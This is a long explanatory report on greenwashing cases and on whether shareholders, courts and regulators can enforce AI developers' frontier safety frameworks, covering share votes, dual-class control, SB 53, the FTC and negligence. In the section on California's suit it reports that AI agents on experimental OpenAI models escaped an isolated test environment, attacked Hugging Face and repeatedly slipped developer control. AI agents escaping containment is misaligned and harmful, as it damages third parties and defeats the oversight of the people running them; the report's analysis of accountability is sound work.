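In March 2024 the District Court of Amsterdam (2024) found that KLM had made vague claims about environmental benefits and overstated what its measures could achieve. It ruled against 15 of the 19 statements, according to Linklaters' *Greenwashing in the aviation industry*. The judges thought the term "sustainable aviation fuel" was too absolute. They also found that KLM had not properly supported its claim that such fuel cuts carbon dioxide by at least 75%, according to HAW Hamburg's *Fossielvrij versus KLM*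 (2024).

### Why did Santos win when TotalEnergies and KLM lost?

The audience explains much of the difference. The investor Markovic had in mind expects long-term plans to change, while someone choosing an electricity supplier has less reason to question a slogan. A&O Shearman's *Federal Court of Australia dismisses landmark greenwashing case against Santos* warns that statements like Santos's could still mislead less sophisticated readers. A French court would probably not have considered Santos's documents, because the EU's consumer rules exclude communications meant mainly for investors, such as annual reports.

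The surrounding text also helped Santos. Its publications mentioned customers' emissions, carbon capture and offsets, so the judge could read "clean" and "zero" in that context. TotalEnergies had explained its scenario in its climate reports, but its retail pages mentioned wind farms and biogas but not new oil and gas projects.

Specific details protect a company only if they concern the point in dispute. The page with five reasons to choose TotalEnergies gave exact figures, including 7 gigawatts of renewable capacity and a goal of 100 by 2030. The judges did not find these figures false, but the figures didn't cover the company's plans for oil and gas. KLM's 75% figure did concern the point in dispute, but KLM couldn't support it.

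The burden of proof explains less about these outcomes than one might expect. Australian law required Santos to produce evidence for its target, and Santos won. TotalEnergies lost in Paris, and could have lost even with excellent grounds for its scenario, because the judges never examined its grounds. The Australian rule did help ACCR obtain evidence. Santos had to call its managers as witnesses, and the trial brought out internal emails and board papers. ClientEarth never obtained such documents in its case against Shell's directors. In one email about a draft of the climate report, a Santos director said he took "clean" to mean "totally CO2 emission free?" The judge gave the comment no weight, partly because the draft was not in evidence.

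### What EU law now requires of promises about the future

The EU's Empowering Consumers directive, which has applied since September 2026, asks for more than reasonable grounds. The Paris judges quoted its text in 2025, before it took effect. A company that tells consumers about its future environmental performance, for instance by promising carbon neutrality by 2050, must now have:

- clear and objective commitments that the public can see and verify
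- a detailed and realistic plan for meeting them, with measurable targets, deadlines and the necessary resources
- regular checks by an independent expert, whose conclusions consumers can read

Courts assess claims case by case, but a company can no longer rely on estimates it first reveals at trial. Under these rules, an outside expert could have asked whether Santos's hydrogen estimate included the emissions from production. The directive partly addresses ACCR's complaint about the burden on readers, though for consumers, not investors.

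"Realistic" will probably be the hardest word in the directive to apply. TotalEnergies told the Paris court that its approach already fitted the new rules and that independent third parties had validated its trajectory. The judges did not assess the scenario, so they left open whether a plan that combines carbon neutrality with new oil and gas fields can be realistic. The directive covers only commercial communications, so companies can still argue, as TotalEnergies did about its gas posts, that they were informing the public and not selling anything.

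### What if a company later drops its target?

A company usually doesn't fail a test of reasonable grounds just because it later changes its mind. BP said in 2020 that it would produce 40% less oil and gas by 2030, but abandoned that target in 2025. An Australian judge would ask what BP knew in 2020. If the promise was reasonable then, breaking it later would not make it misleading.

Later events can still be evidence that a company lacked good grounds for a target when it set it. If the company abandons the target within months, before markets or regulations have changed, a judge may infer that it never had good grounds. A company can also lose its grounds while it is still publishing the target. Suppose it sets a well-supported target in 2021, approves projects in 2023 that put the target out of reach, repeats the target in 2024 and announces in 2025 that it is dropping it. The 2024 statement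 would be misleading, although the original target and the 2025 announcement would be proper.

The test therefore gives a company a reason to drop a failing target promptly. Dropping the target gives investors accurate information but does nothing to reduce emissions. Regular checks under the EU directive could shorten how long a company advertises a target it can no longer meet. An expert might notice the problem within a year, whereas ACCR waited more than four years for judgment. But the directive doesn't require companies to keep their targets.

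## Could investors hold AI developers to their safety commitments?

AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which are similar to oil companies' climate plans. In a framework, a developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests its most advanced models for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and says what it will do if a model has them, which is typically to add safeguards before releasing it. Some laws now require large developers to publish a framework, but they still choose most of the terms and can rewrite them.

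In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its framework and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Outsiders must now assess Anthropic's lead as well as its safeguards, and the lead is hard to judge because the company's rivals keep their unreleased models secret.

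Nine months later Anthropic sold shares to the public. In a message that day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that "we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it takes to be confident in their safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He did not make the promise conditional on what competitors do. However, the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus as saying that it will let in outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does. According to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, the company also promises in the prospectus to continue testing before release, but does not guarantee that its measures will succeed.

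These statements may be consistent, since Amodei was talking about the safety of Anthropic's own systems and the prospectus was about the pace of the industry. But an investor who wanted to enforce a promise would first have to work out what the company had promised.

BP's board needed 75% of the vote to revoke two climate resolutions in 2026 because the resolutions were part of the company's constitution. An AI developer's safety framework normally has no such protection, so the developer can change it without asking shareholders.

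### What shareholders have asked for

In 2024 Arjuna Capital, which Exxon was suing at the time, joined the campaign groups Open MIC and Ekō in filing proposals at Meta and at Google's parent company, Alphabet. They wanted each company to report every year on the risks of AI-generated misinformation, how it planned to address them, and how it would measure whether its steps worked. According to Open MIC's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META*, the sponsors wanted the companies to show that they were keeping their commitments. An Arjuna associate said in ESG Investor's *AI Proposals Ask Tech Giants to go “Beyond Platitudes”* that "Responsible AI commitments and qualitative assurances aren't enough".

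The table shows how the main AI proposals did. Most of the figures for 2025 and 2026 come from Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), and the earlier ones come from the proposals' sponsors. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which takes its totals from the company's vote filing, gives the same results for Alphabet, apart from small differences in how it treats abstentions. A blank cell does not mean nobody filed such a proposal.

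| Year | Request | Alphabet | Amazon | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | | | | 21% |
| 2024 | Report on AI misinformation, with measures of progress | 45.7% of independent votes | | 16.7% | |
| 2025 | Report on misuse of outside data in AI | 12.4% | | 9.9% | |
| 2025 | Report on how data centres fit climate targets | | 20.1% | | |
| 2026 | Report on misuse of outside data in AI | 12.3% | | 10.2% | |
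| 2026 | Report on how data centres fit climate targets | 7.4% | 18.4% | 6.9% | |
| 2026 | Report on AI misinformation | 9.3% | | | |
| 2026 | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | | | |
| 2026 | Report on water use in AI development | 1.5% | | | |
| 2026 | Set up a workers' advisory council on AI | | Almost none | | |

None of these proposals asked whether a company was following its frontier safety framework. The closest are the 2024 proposals, which asked for measures of progress, and the climate proposals, which asked Alphabet, Amazon and Meta to reconcile their emissions targets with their spending on AI. Jill Fisch, a law professor, explained the reasoning behind the climate proposals in Raimonde (2026), *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*, saying that a board contradicts itself if it says it is committed to net zero while building plants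 that add to emissions. Shareholders could similarly ask an AI developer, for example, whether its schedule for new models leaves enough time for the tests it has promised.

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Some of the fall probably came from a change in what shareholders requested, because the data proposals did about as well in 2026 as in 2025. But support for the misinformation proposal at Alphabet fell from 45.7% of independent votes in 2024 to about a quarter for a similar request in 2026. By then the big index-fund managers were rejecting nearly all environmental and social proposals, which may explain much of that drop.

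The data proposal came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group. Proposals from such groups usually get 1% or 2% of the vote, so the 12% this one got at Alphabet suggests that concern about AI is less partisan than concern about the climate.

Shareholders were less willing to tell boards how to organise their oversight of AI. Alphabet opposed the audit committee proposal partly by pointing to a risk and compliance committee that it had set up in October 2025. That committee met only once that year, and no public evidence shows that the proposal's sponsors prompted Alphabet to create it.

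### Why 56% of independent votes wasn't enough

Meta's ordinary shares carry one vote each, and a second class carries ten. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, owns about 13.5% of the stock, nearly all of it in ten-vote shares. If Meta had 100 shares, his 13.5 would carry 135 votes and the other 86.5 would carry 86.5, giving him 61% of the total.

The 2024 misinformation proposal at Meta won 56.3% of the independent votes (revised from 53.6%), according to Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024). It won only 16.7% of all votes. If every insider voted against it, these figures imply that independent shareholders cast about 30% of the votes. Even if all of them had supported the proposal, it would have lost by about 70% to 30%.

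Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about 53% of the company's votes, and its directors and officers together hold 54.3%, or 7.7 billion votes. In 2026, shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes on the data proposal, 1.51 billion of them in favour. Official support was 12.3%, but if all the directors and officers voted against the proposal, about 32% of the remaining votes supported it.

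Dual-class shares can also keep a proposal from returning to the ballot. Under Rule 14a-8, a proposal needs 15% support to be resubmitted after two votes in five years and 25% after three, and founders' votes are included in the total. At Meta, a proposal needs about half of the independent votes to reach 15% and about 84% of them to reach 25%.

According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, the data proposal should be eligible again in 2027. That looks wrong, because the proposal has now had two votes and won only about 12% in the second. Alphabet could exclude it, but has rarely tried to exclude proposals.

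Amazon has one vote per share, so its founder has no such advantage, but the company tries to exclude more proposals than Alphabet or Meta. In 2025 it sought to exclude twelve, and four still reached the ballot. In 2026, after SEC staff stopped reviewing most requests, it sought to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot. Exclusions across the market hardly changed that year, but the end of most staff reviews seems to have mattered at Amazon, one of the few large AI companies where outside shareholders could win a vote.

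In 2024, proposals to end the founders' extra votes won 84% of independent votes at Meta and 81% at Alphabet, by the sponsors' count, but the founders can use those extra votes to defeat such proposals.

### Who elects directors at OpenAI and Anthropic?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private, so the public cannot buy its shares on an exchange, and Rule 14a-8 gives nobody a right to put a proposal to its investors. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that the company would not list in 2026. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said it would probably be ready in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI President Brockman says IPO may be possible in 2027* (2026). When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it said a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, would appoint all the directors of the business and could remove them at any time.

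Large investors in a private company can ask for information or veto rights before investing, but such terms are usually confidential. They also have influence without formal rights. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors had no vote, but they pressed for his return, and most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's biggest backer. Altman was back within five days. The episode suggests that investors and employees can sometimes overrule the body that legally controls a developer.

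Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after what CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) calls a record offering of $81.3 billion. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, in this case developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It has five classes of shares, which IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes:

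| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share |
| F (a single share) | A company whose members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly strategic partners | None, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters |

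The Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The founders' single share decides the other three seats and any shareholder proposal. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four of them control the result. The founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*), or roughly 13% of all shares outstanding. Other Class A holders cannot change the outcome "regardless of how they vote", according to the prospectus as quoted in Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

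Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but thezvi says they hold Class N shares. Anthropic has also agreed to buy about $110 billion of computing from each of them. This gives them commercial influence, but as suppliers they gain when Anthropic grows.

The Trust could replace directors, as Engine No. 1 did at Exxon, but without buying shares or winning other shareholders' votes. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, but it can replace a majority of the board, which has that power. In 2023 it chose only one of five directors, as TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported, so its formal power has grown a good deal. But thezvi says the founders and employees together can overrule it, and doubts it will act as a safety body.

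The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in their company for 90 days, followed by a transition of 450 days. Even then, outside shareholders would need time to change the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year.

A shareholder can still file an advisory proposal if Rule 14a-8 remains in force. Someone who bought $25,000 of shares on the first day of trading could submit one from November 2027, and someone who bought only $2,000 would have to wait until November 2029.

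### Could anyone repeat the Exxon campaign?

Engine No. 1 needed contested board seats, votes spread among many shareholders, a record of poor returns at the company, and the support of index-fund managers. The first two conditions depend on who controls the election of directors.

| Company | Who controls the election | Could outsiders win seats? |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Page (27.4% of votes) and Brin (25.3%) | Only if one founder joined them |
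| Meta | Zuckerberg (60.8%) | Not without him |
| Amazon | No one; shares have equal votes | Yes |
| Microsoft | No one; shares have equal votes | Yes |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | No |
| Anthropic | The Trust (four seats) and the founders (three) | Only if four founders agreed |

Amazon and Microsoft are therefore the only two companies where a campaign like the one at Exxon could work in the ordinary way. Both develop AI models, but neither is mainly an AI developer, and a new director at Amazon would have no vote at Anthropic.

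A campaign at either would also lack Engine No. 1's best argument, which was that Exxon had lost half its market value in a decade. Amazon and Microsoft shares are worth several times what they were ten years ago. The other companies have done well too. Alphabet's profit rose by 32% in 2025 to $132 billion, and Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter of 2026. Campaigners might be able to point to poor performance after an accident, but that would be too late to prevent it.

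Index-fund managers supported Engine No. 1 mainly for financial reasons, and they have since turned against environmental and social proposals. They might still vote against directors who ignored a serious safety failure, because they describe such votes as protecting financial value. They are much less likely to replace a profitable company's directors over a weakened safety framework.

Investors for Paris Compliance, a Canadian group that tried to hold companies to their voluntary net-zero promises, closed in 2026. According to Raimonde, the group concluded that "this approach only works at the margins". AI campaigners would have fewer votes to win over than the group had at many companies.

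### What if investors want more speed?

Giving investors more power might make developers less careful, because a pause costs a developer revenue and may let a competitor overtake it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the company's structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests. If ordinary shareholders controlled the board, they could elect directors who would avoid such decisions. The current arrangements shut out investors who want faster releases as well as safety campaigners.

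Anthropic's finances show how that pressure could build. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. If a pause held revenue at the third-quarter level of $17 billion a quarter, a year's revenue would not quite cover the first year's bills. Amodei says that listing made the company financially stronger and more determined to resist such pressure. He has a point in the short run, because Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering and has since raised about $105 billion more. Together, these would cover the coming year's commitments more than three times over. But the later bills are much larger, and paying them will require a lot more revenue.

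But founders' control doesn't guarantee caution. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause nine months before the public could buy its shares, so public investors couldn't have voted for the change. Competition between developers can weaken a commitment even when outside shareholders have no power.

Shareholders' safety complaints can also prove financially important. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who had raised the subject at its meetings. The settlement weakens the claim that these activists were asking Meta to sacrifice profit, though it does not show that their proposals would have prevented the harm.

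A more general reply, which Engine No. 1 also used at Exxon, is that diversified investors bear some of the damage that one company does to the others they own. Anthropic's prospectus acknowledges part of this risk. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, it says that a serious incident involving any advanced AI could hurt the whole industry, and that a catastrophe could cause more damage than the company can insure against. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so people outside the company would bear the rest.

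Suppose a fund has $3 in one AI developer and $97 in other companies. Skipping a safety test would let the developer release its model sooner and raise the developer's value by 10%, but it would add a 1% chance of an accident that wipes out the developer and cuts the value of everything else by 40%. The fund would gain 30 cents from the earlier release and lose about 42 cents on average from the added risk, so it should want the developer to run the test. An investor with $100 in the developer and nothing else would gain $10 and lose about $1.10 on average, so that investor should want the developer to skip it.

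The numbers are invented, and the result depends on them. If the added risk were 0.5%, the fund would lose only about 21 cents and should also want to skip the test. Nobody can estimate that probability with nearly enough precision. The fund's interests also change as AI companies become a larger share of the market. If it had $30 in AI companies and they all rose by 10%, it would gain $3, far more than the expected cost of the accident.

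One developer's gain may come from customers who leave another, in which case a fund that owns both earns little from their race but still bears the risk of an accident. The fund would do best if all the developers slowed down together. But a fund manager that pressed them to do so would risk an antitrust claim like the one Texas and other states brought over coal.

A manager could more safely ask each developer to report whether it had followed its own framework and to explain any changes to that framework. The developers would not have to coordinate, and the manager would not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Arjuna and its partners made a similar request in 2024, when they asked Meta and Alphabet to measure whether the companies' precautions worked.

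## Could courts hold AI developers to their safety commitments?

A shareholder can ask an AI developer whether it followed its own framework, but a judge can order the company to hand over the test results. In 2026 state governments made the most ambitious attempts to use the courts this way. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that the company had broken its own safety policies.

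General laws against deception, negligence and mismanagement can apply to a safety promise, although legislators wrote none of them with AI in mind. Since January 2026, a more specific California statute, SB 53, has also required the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

### Investors and "AI-washing"

"AI-washing" means exaggerating what a company's AI does. In March 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000. Delphia had falsely told clients that it used their personal data in a machine-learning system for picking investments. A year later prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers abroad completed nearly all of them.

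These claims were about the present, so anyone with access to the companies could have checked them. "We tested this model for biological risks before releasing it" is the same kind of statement, and investors could sue under Rule 10b-5 if the company knew the tests had never taken place. A promise to test future models is harder to challenge because of the safe harbour for forward-looking statements.

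People who buy shares in an initial public offering, such as Anthropic's in November, are better protected. The safe harbour doesn't apply, and Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for a material misstatement in its prospectus even if nobody meant to deceive. Rule 10b-5 also covers private sales of OpenAI's shares, but without an efficient public market, buyers have to prove they relied on the statement.

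Investors who sue must also show that they lost money, and a broken safety promise may not cause a loss. A developer that skips a promised test can sell its model sooner, so its share price may go up. Skipping the test will lower the price only if investors find out and disapprove, which may not happen until after an accident.

### The FTC and the states

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer regulator, can act before anyone has lost money. It has to show a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, as Reed Smith explains, but it doesn't have to prove intent. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the detector was 53% accurate on ordinary text.

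In the summer of 2026 the FTC began investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). In October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas for documents about security incidents and safeguards and for some of their marketing materials (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). It could use these to compare what the companies advertised with what they did. At the start of October the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

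If the FTC wins a case, the likely result is an order. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can seek penalties whenever the company breaks the order. An order to carry out the tests a developer advertises would therefore make a voluntary promise binding, typically for 20 years.

State attorneys general can often seek penalties immediately. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, asking for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults. Arkansas also seeks a very broad remedy for allegedly misleading parents about a chatbot. It wants to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI has more safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*.

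California's suit is more directly about safety commitments. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had assured the public that it tested such models under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents were escaping, "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

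An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical reports and strengthened its safeguards (Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

The state is suing under its public nuisance law and its unfair competition law, which covers deceptive business practices. OpenAI can answer the deception claim by arguing that few people choose a chatbot because of how its developer isolates test systems. TotalEnergies avoided liability for most of its climate messages by arguing, similarly, that it had not been selling anything to the people who read them.

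For the nuisance claim, California has to show that OpenAI's testing threatens the public at large, not only one company, but it doesn't have to show that anyone was misled. It can cite a 2017 decision in which a California appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous. That case differs in that the paint was already on the walls, while another escape from an OpenAI test is only a risk.

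California wants the court to order monitoring and secure testing, and it is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total will depend on how the judge counts violations. Eighty losses of control would cost OpenAI $200,000, but one misleading statement counted once for each of a million users would cost $2.5 billion.

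### Directors and the public purpose

OpenAI's for-profit arm and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so their shareholders can bring *Caremark* claims against directors who fail in bad faith to oversee the company. A published safety framework could help shareholders because it names the dangers the company considers most serious, and directors would struggle to argue that these weren't central to the business. But at least until recently, if the board had read the safety reports and released the model anyway, a judge would probably have treated that decision as a business risk.

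SB 53 weakens that defence for the companies it covers, because a company that violates its framework now also breaks the law. Delaware directors may not knowingly let a company break the law to make money. As a judge put it in a 2011 case about the coal company Massey Energy, "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." Shareholders would still have to prove that the directors knew about the violation.

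A separate kind of claim enforces the directors' duty to balance shareholders' returns against the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects. A judge will normally accept an informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgement would have made it. The people the purpose is meant to benefit can't sue.

Shareholders can sue over the balancing only if together they own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March, so a claim there would require shares worth about $17 billion. At Anthropic's opening price of $111.50, $2 million bought about 18,000 shares, or roughly 0.0001% of the company. If OpenAI goes public, its threshold will also drop to $2 million. Listing therefore makes this claim much easier to bring, even where founders or a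 foundation still control the board.

### Charity law and the OpenAI restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Elon Musk was one of its main early donors. He sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed its charitable mission by becoming a business. He asked for up to $150 billion in damages, the removal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, and a reversal of its 2025 restructuring.

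On 18 May 2026, after a month-long trial, a jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The time limit was three years for the claim of breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it, and Musk said he would appeal. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that an antitrust claim remained open.

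The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise to donors. Time limits cause problems when a company changes direction gradually, because someone who sues at the first sign of trouble may not have a valid claim yet, but may miss the deadline by waiting for proof.

State attorneys general have more power over charities than donors do, because they supervise them on the public's behalf. In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for several commitments. On safety and security questions, the business's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The nonprofit's safety committee can block a model's release, even if the model passes the tests in the company's framework. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

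These undertakings are firmer than most safety frameworks, but they allow the committee to stop releases without requiring it to. Outsiders can only ask the attorneys general to enforce them. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, urged California to revisit its agreement after evidence emerged at Musk's trial (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026).

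### Negligence

People harmed by an AI system can sue for negligence without having seen or relied on any promise. They must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused their injury. The rules differ by state, and many judges are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses.

American judges sometimes decide whether a defendant took enough care by using a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Under the formula, a defendant is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose an extra month of testing costs $5 million and would eliminate a 1% chance of a $1 billion accident. The expected loss is $10 million, which is more than the tests cost, so a developer that skipped them would be negligent under the formula.

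A developer's safety framework is useful evidence that it had foreseen the danger and knew of a precaution. But judges don't usually treat a company's own policy as the legal standard, partly because that would punish companies for setting themselves higher standards than the law does. A developer also can't safely defend itself by pointing out that its competitors were just as careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for not carrying working radios, although most tugs at the time had none.

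Internal warnings may damage a developer's defense in court more than anything in its safety framework. In November 2025 seven people or families sued OpenAI over harm from its chatbot, claiming that the company released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Claimants must also prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the injury, which is hard when a model's user caused part of the harm.

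### What SB 53 makes binding

SB 53 applies in full to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. Each must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters. The framework must describe how the developer measures dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects its models from theft, and manages the dangers of using them internally. A separate clause penalises a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

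The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether the developer is following its framework. It makes an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misreads its framework and wrongly reports that it complied may escape the ban on false statements, but it has still failed to comply.

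Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties, which depend on how serious the violation was and can't exceed $1 million each. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion works out to about $1 million every eight minutes.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent allegation of a breach in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having "high" cyber capabilities. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to keep such a model from acting on its own against the company's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for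 long periods.

The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the potential violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. If the framework was ambiguous, OpenAI benefited from drafting it imprecisely.

The Midas Project's second allegation, in September, should be easier to check. The group accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries of such assessments when they release a new model. A judge could settle much of this dispute by looking for the documents, much as the Paris judges looked for customers' emissions in TotalEnergies'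 vigilance plan.

The front page of California's November complaint cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. However, an unfair competition claim can rest on the breach of another law, so a breach of SB 53 could still support one here.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's model. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028, so auditors would check compliance even without a leak or an accident.

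The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they have published a safety framework. Many have also signed a voluntary code of practice that commits them to write a framework and carry it out, which is one way to show that they comply with the Act.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate of $68 billion a year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model or order the developer to withdraw it. The Commission decides whether to act, and people outside a company can do little more than send it evidence.

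### Two promises, one broken test

Suppose a developer publishes one of these two sentences:

- Firm: "We will not deploy a model that could help make a biological weapon unless outside testers confirm that its safeguards work."
- Soft: "We aim to have outside testers check our models' safeguards before deployment."

It then releases a dangerous model without any outside testing.

| Route | Who can bring the case | Firm promise | Soft promise |
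|---|---|---|---|
| Misstatement to investors | Buyers of the shares; the SEC | Good claim if the company repeated the promise after deciding to break it; private investors also need a loss | Weak, unless the company never had that aim |
| Consumer law | FTC, state attorneys general, sometimes consumers | Good claim if the promise mattered to customers and the company was ignoring it | Possible if the company made no attempt |
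| Oversight by directors | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Possible if directors knowingly allowed the breach | Very hard |
| Public benefit purpose | Shareholders with 2%, or $2 million of listed shares | Evidence that directors neglected the purpose | Little help |
| Charity law | Mainly attorneys general; applies to OpenAI's nonprofit | Depends on the mission and the 2025 undertakings | The same |
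| Negligence | People the model injures | Strong evidence that the company knew what care was needed | Some evidence of the same thing |
| SB 53 or RAISE | State attorney general | A breach | Probably no breach if the company made some effort |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The Commission can act if the safeguards are inadequate | The same |

Soft wording protects a developer most under SB 53, because that law enforces the developer's own text. It helps much less in a negligence case or under the EU's rules, where judges or regulators apply a standard that the developer didn't write.

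### Would audits or notice periods stop the softening?

A developer's lawyers will therefore want to replace "will not" with "aim to". The $1 million penalty gives a large company little reason to change the wording, but proof of a breach could also support a claim against its directors or a consumer suit, where much more money may be at stake. But business customers may want firm assurances, and a vague framework may not satisfy the European Commission.

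SB 53 does little to prevent developers from softening their commitments, because it requires them to describe their approach to each risk but sets no minimum standard. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls it a "foundational but limited regulatory regime". The French vigilance law, by contrast, lets judges ask whether a company's measures are appropriate. According to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it.

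Audits would make firm promises more valuable. If a developer promises that outside testers will approve a model before its release, an auditor with access to test records can establish whether they did. At present an attorney general usually has to learn that from an employee or an incident. With a soft promise, an auditor can report only that the company made some effort, or that the promise is too vague to check. Such a finding would at least embarrass the company if the auditor had to publish it. But audits also make broken promises easier to detect, which gives companies another reason to promise less. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer may also not investigate thoroughly.

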